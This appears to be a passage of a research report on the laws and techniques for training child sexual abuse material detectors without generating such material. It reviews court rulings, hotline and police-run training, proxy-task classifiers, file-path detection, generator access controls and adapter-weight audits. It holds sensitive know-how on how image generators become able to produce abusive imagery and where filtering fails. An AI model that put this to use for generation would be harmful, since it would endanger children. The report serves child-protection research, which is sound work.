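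A separate temporary law, in force until 3 April 2028, lets online services voluntarily detect, report and remove CSAM. It allows a platform to run a detector on its users' content, but it doesn't permit anyone to generate CSAM to train one. Negotiations on a permanent detection law continue.

### The American possession ruling

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech complicates bans on images of invented children. The Supreme Court struck down one such ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), partly because no child had been abused to make the images. But the Constitution doesn't protect the production or sale of obscene material. Congress responded to the ruling in 2003 with 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which bans obscene images of minors even if the child in the image doesn't exist.

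In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors used the 2003 law against a Wisconsin man accused of generating obscene images of children. The trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing them at home, citing *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the government can't punish people merely for keeping obscene material in their homes. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. The charges of producing and distributing the images remain.

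The ruling would be of little use to a company that wanted to generate CSAM for a detector, for several reasons:

- **It concerns possession, and the company would also have to produce the images.** Production carries a minimum sentence of five years and a maximum of twenty under the same statute.
- **The protection depends on the privacy of the home.** An office or a rented server is not a home, and sending the images to a colleague or a labelling firm could count as distribution.
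- **It doesn't extend to images of real children.** The Supreme Court held in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) that states can ban people from possessing these even at home. That would include any photographs the generator had memorised.
- **Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow it.** Most states also have laws of their own on generated CSAM.

Material with serious scientific value isn't legally obscene, but courts look for that value in the work itself. An image probably doesn't gain it just because a program learns from the image. If the company argued otherwise and lost, it would already have produced thousands of illegal images.

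Realistic images may also break the main federal law on child pornography, which covers computer-generated images that people can't distinguish from photographs of real minors. A defendant has a defence if nobody used an actual minor to produce the image and it doesn't show an identifiable child. This defence may not hold for images from diffusion models, because training a model on photographs of real children might count as using an actual minor.

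Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that in 2002 the Supreme Court couldn't have imagined AI-generated CSAM at this scale, and that its reasons for protecting virtual images need to be reconsidered. The case for reconsidering them is strong because generated CSAM harms real children. If the Court reduced that protection, detector builders would probably have even less freedom than they have now.

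Neither federal statute contains an exception for research or for training detectors. Both have a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them, which doesn't cover building a training set. Platforms that find CSAM on their own services must preserve what they report for a year, and since 2024 they have been allowed to keep it longer to reduce online child sexual exploitation. This rule applies only to material that users have uploaded, so it doesn't cover images a platform generates itself.

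These statutes also cover images, not models. An American company might therefore commit no offence under them by possessing a specialised generator, but it couldn't legally use the generator for its intended purpose.

### Fraud records and data protection

Generating fraud records is legal because an invented payment is not itself a fraud. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 does contain an offence resembling section 46A, that of making or supplying an article, including a program or electronic data, for use in fraud. The purpose of training a detector does little to protect a CSAM generator, but it is enough to make a fraud generator lawful when a bank is training its own detector, because the bank doesn't intend anyone to use the generated payments to commit fraud.

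For fraud generators, the main constraint in the UK and the EU is data protection law. A bank that trains a generator on real payments is processing its customers' personal data, so it needs a legal basis and must use no more data than necessary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, which is a good starting point for establishing that basis. Mistakes usually lead to fines for the company rather than prison for its staff.

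Generated records are easier to share than real ones if nobody can link them to a customer, because data protection law doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. The bank therefore needs to check for near-copies of real records before it treats the generated ones as anonymous. It can run that check on data it already holds legally. A company that wanted to check generated CSAM for copies of real victims' photographs would first have to make the CSAM and obtain the photographs.

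| | Clearly barred | Allowed on conditions | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM in the UK | Making images without a defence | Testing whether a model can make CSAM, once regulations exist and ministers authorise the tester | Whether the defence for preventing crime could ever cover training a detector |
| CSAM in the EU | Providing a system intended to make CSAM, or using any system to make it, without a defence | Some investigations and authorised tests, depending on national law | Whether any national defence for scientific work covers training a detector |
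| CSAM in the US | Producing or distributing obscene images of children, real or invented | Keeping CSAM that a platform has found and reported | How federal law applies to realistic images of invented children that are not obscene |
| Fraud records in the UK and EU | Making records for use in fraud | Training a generator on customers' payments, under data protection law | When a generated record is close enough to a real one to count as personal data |

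## Building CSAM detectors without generating CSAM

Developers of CSAM detectors have two main ways to avoid generating the images. They can send their software to an organisation that is legally allowed to hold real CSAM, or they can train on lawful material that shares some features with it. Many projects combine the two, training mostly on lawful pictures and asking the police to run the last step.

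### Training at a Polish hotline

Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline that belongs to the research institute NASK, takes reports of illegal content from internet users. Its staff are allowed to view and label the images. For *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) trained a detector on the hotline's collection without seeing the illegal images. They ran their programs on an isolated server and received only aggregate results, such as error rates.

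The hotline's staff first sort each image into one of ten categories, which separate several kinds of CSAM from adult pornography and from non-sexual pictures. For some images they also outline each person and note their age and sex. A few categories had too few images to learn from, so the researchers merged all ten into three classes: sexual activity, sexual posing and neutral. The fully labelled set has 7,688 images, 2,770 of them neutral. Nearly half of the neutral images contain nudity or mildly erotic content, which makes the test harder than one with ordinary holiday photographs.

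The training loss has two equally weighted parts:

L = ½L₂ + ½L₃

L₂ penalises confusing explicit images with neutral ones, and L₃ penalises any confusion among the three classes. Suppose the network gives the correct explicit class a probability of 20%. The loss is 0.86 if it gives 70% to the other explicit class, but 1.41 if it gives that 70% to neutral. The network therefore learns mainly to avoid the mistake that would let an illegal image through.

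The best network trained on the hotline's images alone separated explicit from neutral images with 89.6% accuracy. Training first on ordinary photographs and some of the hotline's less fully labelled images raised this to 90.2%, and adding adult pornography made no difference. A network trained only on adult pornography and ordinary photographs reached 71.0%. Always answering "explicit" would score 64%, so training on lawful images helped very little with this collection. The adult dataset's format may partly explain the gap, because it consists of video frames, many of them close-ups or near-copies of each other.

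The network detects only whether an image is sexually explicit, so these figures don't measure CSAM detection. The complete system would also need an age estimator, which the study didn't test. Only 3% of the people outlined in the images are boys, so the network's accuracy on images of boys is especially uncertain.

Errors are also hard to fix when researchers can't view the illegal images. Gutfeter and colleagues couldn't look at the ones their network got wrong, so they studied its false alarms on public photographs. Many showed people eating, or hands close to the camera. Adding ordinary photographs to the training data cut the false positive rate on such pictures from 1.6% to 0.8%.

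A 2018 study also found that training on real material helps. On images held by Brazil's federal police, a model trained on real CSAM reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for a public adult-content classifier, according to *CSA-Graphs* (Caetano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2026). But a detector trained this way is hard to share, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training images from a model. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for this reason, the British government forbids even the police from training models on its national database of child abuse images.

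### Splitting the task into nudity and age

A developer without access to CSAM can train one classifier to recognise adult pornography and another to recognise children, then flag images that trigger both. Each classifier needs only lawful images, but Coelho and colleagues note that UNICEF guidance advises against gathering children's photographs online without proper consent.

Macedo Neto (2019), in *CSAM Detection based on Age Estimation From Faces*, built a CSAM detector from Yahoo's public adult-content classifier, a face detector and an age estimator. Brazil's federal police hold the test set, RCPD, which has 2,138 images. Of these, 836 count as CSAM because they contain nudity or sexual activity and a child of 13 or younger.

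| Part | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-content classifier | 85.8% | 81.0% | 95.2% |
| Child detector | 82.6% | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| Both combined | 79.8% | 80.7% | 63.6% |

The combined detector missed 304 of the 836 CSAM images, although the adult-content classifier worked well on real cases and the age estimator had told children from adults with 94.1% accuracy on public photographs of faces. The detector flags an image only if it passes both tests, so it misses any image that either part misses. If the two parts made unrelated errors, the combined recall would be the product of their recalls, 95.2% × 72.3%, or 69%.

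The rest of the shortfall comes from missing faces. Of the 402 other pictures of children in the set, 401 show a child's face, but only 664 of the 836 CSAM images do. That puts a fifth of the CSAM out of reach before either classifier makes a mistake. Macedo Neto's figures imply that the child detector found about 84% of the pictures with a child's face in them. Multiplying the three rates gives

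79.4% × 84.0% × 95.2% = 63.5%

which almost exactly matches the measured recall. A test on public portraits can't reveal this weakness, because every picture in it has a face.

The test's age limit is also too low. The law in the UK, the EU and the US protects everyone under 18, but in this test a picture of a 16-year-old counts as adult. A detector with a perfect score could still miss a large amount of illegal material.

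A developer can soften the "both must fire" rule by adding up evidence. The European police project 4NSEEK combines an adult-content classifier, an age estimator, a body-part detector and a file-name classifier into a score from 0 to 9, so strong evidence from one could make up for a hidden face. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2020) tested only the adult-content classifier, and only on 6,000 adult and ordinary images. The same Yahoo classifier was 74% accurate on these, compared with 85.8% on the Brazilian images. Accuracy on lawful images can therefore underestimate a classifier's accuracy on abuse images as well as overestimate it.

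### Proxy tasks with a small final stage

Coelho and colleagues use the term "proxy tasks" for lawful tasks related to CSAM detection that researchers can study openly, such as estimating age and detecting nudity. They chose room recognition, since police say that most CSAM shows indoor scenes. They used few-shot learning, in which a network trained on public photographs turns each picture into a list of numbers. The program classifies a new picture by comparing its list with those of five labelled examples per class and picking the closest class, so the network needs no further training on illegal images.

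The network recognised eight kinds of room with 73.5% accuracy on public photographs. A police officer then labelled 374 images from real cases by room. The network was 63.4% accurate when given five police images per room as examples, but only 43.4% accurate when given public photographs as examples. Police had warned that bedrooms in the public dataset look as if they came from a magazine.

The room alone is weak evidence of abuse. When the program instead compared each image with five CSAM examples and five other examples, it reached 65.4% accuracy on a test where guessing would give 50%. It caught 91% of the CSAM but also flagged about 60% of the other images. Coelho and colleagues had the police run only their best model, and only once, to limit the police's workload.

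Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying by Proxy*, combined many such signals:

1. Seven public models analyse each image for nudity, objects, body pose, type of room, age and gender, and skin tone.
2. The software keeps each model's internal numbers and compresses them from 7,041 values per image to 753.
3. A police officer trains a small set of boosted decision trees on these numbers, with labels from real cases.

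The researchers train only the decision trees on CSAM, so they can publish everything else. The software can also estimate how much each signal contributed to a decision, which investigators want to know.

The headline result, a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, comes from the validation set, which the researchers also used to choose the best of all possible combinations of models. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless images not flagged. On separate test images, the same combination reached 87.0%, with a recall of 84.0%. DINO, a general-purpose image network, reached 86.1%, with a higher recall of 86.5%. The recall figures imply that the test set had 156 CSAM images, so DINO found four more. The proxy tasks raised fewer false alarms and are easier to explain, but they weren't clearly more accurate.

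The test may also be a weaker measure of recognising children than it seems. Nudity features alone scored 90.5% on the validation set. Only 286 of the Brazilian images are adult pornography, so a perfect nudity detector that ignored age would have a balanced accuracy of about 89%. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Earlier work had found adult pornography the hardest category to tell from CSAM, so a collection with more adult pornography would be a much better test.

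Information may also have leaked between the training and test sets. A police expert noticed that the age model placed pictures of the same person close together. The researchers say they balanced the two sets by class, but don't mention keeping each person's pictures in one set, so the trees may partly have learned to recognise particular victims. The expert also saw that the nudity model placed young girls in swimwear near adult pornography, and boys in swimwear further away. On a platform, this could cause more false alarms on family photographs of girls.

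Both this detector and Macedo Neto's wrongly flagged about 10% of the non-CSAM images, which is far too many for a platform where CSAM is rare. The detectors suit police better, because CSAM may make up a large share of the images on a suspect's hard drive and an officer will check the results anyway.

### Letting outsiders check the work

Researchers often can't compare detectors because each team tests on images that others can't use. Caetano and colleagues list 13 datasets of real CSAM, and most appear in only one study. Brazil's police offer a partial solution by running other people's programs on the RCPD dataset and returning the results. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) presents tools that describe a CSAM dataset to researchers who never see it.

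*CSA-Graphs* goes further by releasing two kinds of diagram made from 1,630 of the Brazilian images, in place of the images themselves. One lists objects and how they relate, such as a cup in front of a person, and the other marks the positions of joints and facial points. The researchers checked the diagrams before release and require applicants to explain their purpose and accept conditions. A detector that used both kinds reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. This is well below the results from full images, but outsiders can repeat the experiment.

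Developers with no police partner can test their detectors much less thoroughly. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* describes a detector based on faces, age and adult content. Its developers used no real CSAM, so they could measure its speed and false alarms but not how much CSAM it would find.

### File names and folders

A detector can use a file's path, the text that gives its name and folders, instead of its image. Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) trained such a detector in *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. People who trade CSAM often use a particular vocabulary in these names. The paths came from Project VIC, an organisation that supports investigators, and covered about 1.01 million files on 55,312 storage systems. The researchers kept all paths from each system together when they split the data, so the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising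 a person's folders.

Their best network processed the paths character by character and reached 97% accuracy and 94% recall. On harmless paths from other sources, the paper gives a false positive rate of 0.5% in one place and about 1% in another. At a prevalence of 0.1% and the same recall, precision would be between 9% and 16%. Recall also stayed high when the researchers altered paths to imitate someone trying to avoid detection.

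The 94% recall covers more than CSAM, however. Of the 292,552 paths that counted as positive, only 33,901 belonged to files labelled as CSAM. Most of the others belonged to a broader category of exploitative material or images of people whose age was hard to judge. The network missed about 17,500 positives, so in principle it could have missed half of the CSAM and still had the same recall. It also has no useful information when a camera or an app has named the file automatically. File paths seem most useful for deciding which of many drives or accounts to examine first.

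### CSAM in a public nudity dataset

Training on adult images is lawful only if the people in them are adults. NudeNet, one of the detectors Qu and colleagues tested on unsafe pictures, shares its name with a collection of more than 700,000 images taken from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the collection contained nearly 680 images the charity knew or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful material showing minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims.

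That is about one image in a thousand, and the true number may be higher because the charity searched only for CSAM it had seen before. Anyone had been able to download the collection since June 2019. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined, 13 had used the images themselves. Those researchers, who were trying to build tools against harmful content, may have unknowingly held CSAM for years.

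The website removed the images after the charity contacted it. The charity recommends that people who distribute or use such datasets check them for CSAM, if necessary with an organisation that can verify the images. Other laboratories have relied on similar sources. He, Wilson and colleagues, from a laboratory run by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, used adult images from Reddit instead of CSAM in *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024). They acknowledged the ethical problem with scraped sexual images and said they used them to allow comparison with other work.

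### How the substitutes compare with generation

None of these projects trained a detector on CSAM from a diffusion model. This finding does not come from a systematic search, and it excludes commercial detectors, whose developers may have tried it privately. Pereira and colleagues mention one earlier project that used synthetic images, which they call unrealistic, and Caetano and colleagues cite a survey that covers both simulated and real imagery. An example may therefore exist, but this section has no published accuracy figure to compare with the substitutes.

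| Approach | Result on real cases | Legal position | Staff exposure | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at a hotline | 90% accuracy, for explicit content only | Needs an authorised body | Hotline staff label images they already receive | Outsiders can't see the images or safely receive the model |
| Nudity and age classifiers | 80% accuracy, 64% recall | Lawful if the training images are | Police run the test | Anyone can check the parts, but not the whole |
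| Proxy tasks and a final stage | 87% balanced accuracy, 84% recall | Police must train the final stage | Police label and review some images | Everything except the final stage can be public |
| File paths | 97% accuracy, 94% recall, for a broader category | Paths aren't CSAM, but may contain personal data | None for developers | Others need access to the paths |
| Generated CSAM | None found | Usually a crime without a specific defence | Someone must check new illegal images | Outsiders can't lawfully receive the images |

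The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the approaches. The Polish results suggest that lawful pictures alone leave a large gap, which is the best argument for wanting something closer to real CSAM. Generated images might close part of that gap, but a developer could find out only if an authorised body tested the detector on real images. A body that can run that test can often train a small final stage on the same images, as Brazil's police did, in which case the developer may not need a generator. This wouldn't work where the rules forbid training on the images, as Coelho and colleagues report for the British database.

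## Controls on the generator and on what leaves it

Nobody seems to have published a complete set of rules for running a generator of harmful content, but several organisations have covered parts of the subject. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (Johansson, Bright and colleagues, 2024) gives recommendations from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, deals with image generators. *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025) gives banks advice from the Synthetic Data Expert Group. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, convened the group, but the advice is not official guidance.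 Because these documents leave gaps, some of the controls below are inferences from the ways a generator can do harm.

### Before anyone trains the generator

Johansson and colleagues recommend that, before generating artificial data, a team explain in writing why its existing data aren't enough, what the new data will be used for, and how it will store and evaluate them. This makes it harder to reuse the data for a purpose that nobody approved.

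Vague justifications are easy to write, so requiring numbers would help, although this is an inference. A platform might write that its detector finds 70% of violent pictures at a precision of 50%, and that it will abandon the generator unless recall rises to at least 75% at the same precision. It would need to test on far more than 100 real violent pictures, because chance could hide a five-point change in a smaller test.

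The FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group also advises firms to ask whether another method would solve the problem better. The results on card fraud and rare image classes suggest which methods to try. Before generating examples, a bank should at least tune its threshold and try class weights and SMOTE, and a platform should search its own uploads for more real examples.

The same group recommends involving legal, compliance and ethics staff early and recording the risks they find. For harmful images, a strong inference is that the lawyers should also be able to stop the project, because staff could go to prison for a mistake. Legal review would normally end a project involving CSAM at this stage. Approvals should expire and require renewal, because the law can change.

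### Filtering the generator's training data

Thorn describes two ways a general image model can become able to produce CSAM. It may have trained on enough CSAM to reproduce it, or it may have learned about children and about adult sexual content separately and be able to combine them. Thorn therefore considers removing CSAM from training data necessary but not sufficient. It recommends that developers find, remove and report any CSAM in their data, and that they also avoid training one model on both pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults. In 2024 ten companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, committed to child safety principles that Thorn drew up with another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human.

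Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well developers could remove pictures of children from training data. They compared more than 20 automatic methods on two collections of captioned pictures, and the best found 94% of the pictures that showed a child. In a collection of a billion pictures, if one in twenty showed a child, that method would leave three million pictures of children in the data.

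The researchers then trained image models on filtered and unfiltered data and had people judge whether the output showed a child wearing glasses, a harmless proxy for CSAM. Filtering made such pictures only modestly harder to produce. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a developer keeps the model's weights private and none when they are public.

Filtering also changed the images the models generated for harmless prompts. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Koltermann (2026) reports that the women generated for the prompt "mother" looked noticeably older after filtering. Pictures of children tend to show parents, toys and playgrounds, so removing them makes those rarer in the training data too. A detector trained on harmless pictures from such a generator would have few family scenes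 to learn from, and might raise more false alarms on real family photographs.

Someone who fine-tunes a generator to make training examples for a detector has far fewer images to filter. Suppose a platform has 5,000 photographs of violence, of which 200 show children. The best automatic method would miss about 12 of those, and a person could find them by checking the photographs it didn't flag. But the general model being fine-tuned has usually already learned from millions of other pictures, including many of children, and filtering the 5,000 doesn't undo that. Filtering is still worth doing, mainly because a generator can't memorise a victim's photograph if it was never trained on it.

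Removing every picture of a person from the generator's training data is a more drastic option. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model trained this way, whose developers could not get it to draw people by prompting. Such a generator might be suitable for training a detector of weapons or drugs, but a detector of assaults needs pictures of people.

### While the generator runs

The FCA's expert group suggests that firms consider restricting access to artificial data, limiting its export and monitoring its use in a secure environment. Johansson and colleagues want only authorised people to handle sensitive material, and ask teams to consider how they pay and protect the people who label it. The more specific controls below are inferences.

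Keeping the generator on a computer with no internet connection protects it from most outside attackers and from accidental uploads. An employee who is allowed to copy files from that computer could still leak them. The team can reduce the need for copying by training the detector on the same computer, much as researchers did at the Polish hotline.

Each user of the generator should have a personal account, and the system should record who requested what, when, and how many pictures it produced. Logs can deter misuse and help an investigator afterwards, but they don't block it. They work only if someone outside the project reads them and users can't edit them.

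**A fixed quota** limits how many pictures a dishonest user can make, but not how bad each one is. The team can set the quota by calculating how many pictures it needs. In the tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 89% of the pictures requested as gore showed gore, so a team that wanted 8,000 such pictures would need about 9,000 requests. A limit of 10,000 would leave some margin. Better still, the team could release the quota in batches of 2,000, retrain the detector after each batch and stop when the detector no longer improves on real pictures. Extra generated examples soon stopped helping in the experiments on fraud and on ImageNet, so many projects would probably stop early.

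Users could choose from a list of approved descriptions instead of typing their own prompts, so nobody could ask for a particular person or for something more extreme than the detector needs. Google similarly built its descriptions for ShieldGemma 2 from written taxonomies. The team should try each description many times before approving it, because the same prompt can produce a harmless picture one time and an unsafe one the next.

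The quota and the prompt list are part of the software around the generator, so they don't restrict anyone who has copied the weights. The weights therefore need the strictest protection. They should stay encrypted on one machine, and most users should be able to request pictures but not open the weights file.

### What the team may release

Johansson and colleagues recommend sharing artificial data about online harms only with trusted parties who have a legitimate need for it. They argue that the release of generators should be controlled too, but admit that the best way to do so is unclear. In one of their examples, a researcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a lightly moderated forum with a lot of racist abuse, and then let it post there. It wrote about 15,000 similarly abusive posts in a day.

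A sensible rule, though an inferred one, is to release the detector and never the generator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warns that publishing a model's weights can spread harmful abilities quickly and irreversibly. For example, Thorn reports that in 2024 a popular image model, whose training data had contained CSAM, disappeared from one large hosting site after campaigners contacted some of the organisations involved, but other sites continued to offer it.

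Releasing the detector may reveal training pictures, and anyone who has it can look for harmful content that it misses. A team can reduce both risks by running the detector as a service for approved platforms instead of publishing it, but this makes it harder for outside researchers to check the detector's accuracy.

### Labels, hashes and deletion

In *Transparency*, the UK Statistics Authority advises teams to label artificial datasets clearly and audit them regularly. Johansson and colleagues want teams to record where each dataset came from and how they used it. Otherwise, a later project may unknowingly train a generator on generated data, and its output may move further from reality each time this happens.

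A label stored with a picture may not survive copying, so the team should also keep a perceptual hash of every generated picture. If a copy leaked, the police could match it against the stored hashes and learn that it was generated, instead of searching for a victim who doesn't exist. This recommendation is inferred from how platforms already use hashes. The stored hashes would not help with new pictures made with a stolen generator.

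The case for deletion on a fixed date is also an inference, but Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) already plan something similar. In *Evaluation without Generation*, they say they will delete all their adult-content datasets and the adapters trained on them when the paper comes out. A fixed date limits how long the risk can build up. If a stored generator has a 2% chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak is nearly 10% over five years, compared with about 1% if the team deletes it after six months.

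The team should delete the generator's weights first, as soon as the last batch is finished, because they can produce new pictures. It may need the pictures until the detector has passed its tests. After that, it can delete them and keep the hashes, the logs and a written account of the method. Once the pictures are deleted, the team can't retrain the detector on them or let others repeat the work. The team also has to delete backups and any copies that contractors hold, and nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

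### Reading an adapter's weights

People usually test what an image generator can do by asking it for pictures. Nobody can safely do this for CSAM without specific legal protection, even to check that a generator built for another purpose can't make it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to examine a model without producing images. The two methods below examine LoRA adapters, the small files that specialise a larger image model.

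*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers first checked whether the descriptions that come with adapters would be enough. They collected information on 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting site and found that only 21% came with a detailed training record. Another 45% gave little beyond the base model, the length of training and a trigger word. Uploaders can also write whatever they like in a description, so the researchers used the weights instead.

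An adapter changes a layer of the network by adding a matrix ΔW to its weights. In the simplest case, that matrix has the form

ΔW = γ w aᵀ, so that ΔW x = γ (a · x) w

where x is the layer's input, a is the pattern the adapter responds to, w is what it adds to the output and γ is its strength. Suppose γ = 3, a = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). For the input (2, 5), the adapter adds 3 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). For the input (0, 5), it adds nothing. The direction w therefore describes what the adapter contributes whenever it is active, and it should depend mainly on the subject that the adapter has learned to draw.

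Real adapters add several such patterns to each layer. Singular value decomposition separates them and ranks them by strength. Africa and colleagues keep only the output direction of the strongest pattern, which they call u₁, and join the directions from all the relevant layers into one list, which has 12,480 numbers for the smallest base model. They then train a simple classifier on these lists, so they never have to run the image model.

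To avoid training adapters on sexual material, they used the apparent age of a face as a harmless proxy and trained 300 adapters on computer-generated faces of children, youths or adults. The classifier separated the three groups with an AUC of 0.993, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. It apparently relied on the subject rather than the training method, because settings such as the learning rate could barely be predicted from u₁.

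The age classifier's confidence was also suitably low on 627 adapters trained on other subjects, such as birds, textures and scenes, where it never gave any age group a probability above 70%. When the researchers trained adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the classifier's score for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces.

The method recognises age well in these tests, but that isn't enough to identify CSAM, because an adapter made for children's book illustrations might also get a high score. The researchers tested no adapters that combined children with sexual content, so it is unknown how well the method finds them. It also needs a separate classifier for each base model, and the tests covered changes to only one part of the image model. Each test adapter had a single subject, whereas people often train real ones on several.

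### Measuring the response to noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, run the model but stop short of making a picture:

1. They attach the adapter to its base model.
2. They feed in random noise, without a prompt, and start the usual denoising process.
3. At each step they record activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network, at a few chosen layers.
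4. They average these numbers over all the steps and many samples of noise.
5. A classifier trained on known adapters uses the averages to decide what kind of adapter it is.

For one layer, the result is

Φ = (1/m) Σ_j (1/T) Σ_t H_t(ν_j)

where ν_j is one of m noise samples, T is the number of steps and H_t is the set of activations at step t. The decoder, which would turn the final numbers into a picture, never runs. In Zewe's account of the project, in *Ghassemi research*, Suriyakumar adds that the team never runs the model all the way to the end. That seems wise, because half-finished output might still count as an indecent photograph in Britain. The researchers also chose not to tune the noise to get a clearer signal, because tuned noise might lead the model towards CSAM and could count as an attempt to make it.

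The test used real CSAM adapters, which remained with organisations authorised to hold them: 18 for one base model, 34 for another and 74 for a third. For comparison, it included around 1,000 adapters for ordinary and adult content from a public site. The method caught every CSAM adapter. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary adapters for two base models and 4.2% for the third. It also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult adapters, but some of those may have been trained on CSAM, so these flags may not all be mistakes.

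The 100% figure that Zewe describes as accuracy in identifying CSAM adapters is recall, and it comes from small samples. A method with a true recall of only 85% would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty. False alarms would also be a problem for a large hosting site. If one in a thousand new adapters were made for CSAM and the false positive rate were 1%, only 9% of the flagged adapters would be CSAM adapters.

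The CSAM adapters may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to their content. For safety reasons, the researchers don't say where they got these adapters. If the adapters' makers shared training habits, the classifier could have learned to recognise those habits. A separate experiment on adult content partly eases this concern. For two of the three base models, the method could tell adapters trained on adult content from ordinary ones but could barely tell apart adapters trained on two ordinary datasets, so it seemed to respond mainly to content. For the third, it appeared to respond to both content and the particular dataset.

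Africa and colleagues compared the two methods on their own adapters. Reading the weights was better at recognising age, with an AUC of 0.993 against 0.967 for the noise method. On a wider test with seven kinds of subject, the noise method was slightly better, with 0.986 against 0.976. Combining them gave 0.993 to 0.995, so each seems to detect something the other misses. The noise method has stronger evidence for detecting CSAM because its developers tested it on real cases. Reading the weights takes much less computation, so a platform could use it on every adapter and run the noise method only on the suspicious ones.

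Neither method can certify that a generator is safe, because both look for signs that someone trained an adapter directly on a certain kind of content, and a general model may be able to produce CSAM without any adapter. Suriyakumar's team hopes to test base models next. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) investigates several ways to detect whether someone fine-tuned a model on illegal images, again without generating such images, and proposes a multi-layer approach. An auditor also needs a copy of the file being tested, which may be illegal to possess, so British auditors may have to wait until ministers use their power to authorise testing.

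### A bank and a platform

A bank that has records of 394 frauds and wants to generate another 394 would mainly worry that the generated records might expose its customers. A platform that has 1,000 violent photographs and wants to generate 8,000 more would have to worry about its staff, the people in its photographs and what a thief could do with the generator.

| Control | Basis | Bank's fraud generator | Platform's violent-image generator |
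|---|---|---|---|
| Written need | Published | Show that thresholds, class weights and SMOTE fall short | Show that searching its own uploads falls short |
| Legal approval | Published for finance, inferred for images | Data protection review | Criminal law advice, with power to stop the project |
| Filtered training data | Published for CSAM, otherwise inferred | Remove names and account numbers | Remove and report CSAM, leave out children and recognisable victims |
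| Secure system | Published in part, full isolation inferred | The bank's usual secure systems, with limited exports | An isolated machine that also trains the detector |
| Quota and approved prompts | Inferred | Unnecessary, because the only request is for more frauds | 10,000 requests in batches, from approved descriptions |
| Checks for copies | Published | Distance checks and membership inference attacks | Comparison with the training photographs, then human review |
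| Audit without images | Research, not guidance | Unnecessary | Check the adapter for signs of CSAM |
| Release | Published in part, detector-only rule inferred | Records only to approved partners, after privacy tests | The detector only |
| Deletion | Inferred | When the frauds are out of date | Weights after the last batch, pictures after the detector passes its tests |

The bank may also consider differential privacy, which both the Turing authors and the FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group discuss. It adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the result very much. In its strictest form, it guarantees that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

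P(result in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given D′)

At ε = 1, including one customer's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little. A smaller ε requires more noise, and with only 394 frauds that noise could hide much of what the generator should learn. Johansson and colleagues warn that privacy methods tend to pull unusual records towards the average, which could make the rarer kinds of fraud less distinct. If the records never leave the bank, restricted access and careful testing may be the better choice.

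The bank's expert advisers also suggest investigating any unexplained improvement, because test data may have leaked into training. They favour time limits on the use of artificial data, since such data reflect the real data only as they were at the time of generation. Both suggestions would suit the platform equally well.

The platform can't rely on differential privacy in the same way, because researchers developed its methods mostly for tables of data, and there is no agreed measure of how much a generated picture reveals about a real one. The platform should instead remove duplicates from its 1,000 photographs, leave out those with recognisable victims, and have someone compare the generated pictures with their closest matches in the training set. If the first batch of 2,000 pictures doesn't improve the detector on real photographs, the platform should delete the generator without using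 the remaining 8,000 requests.
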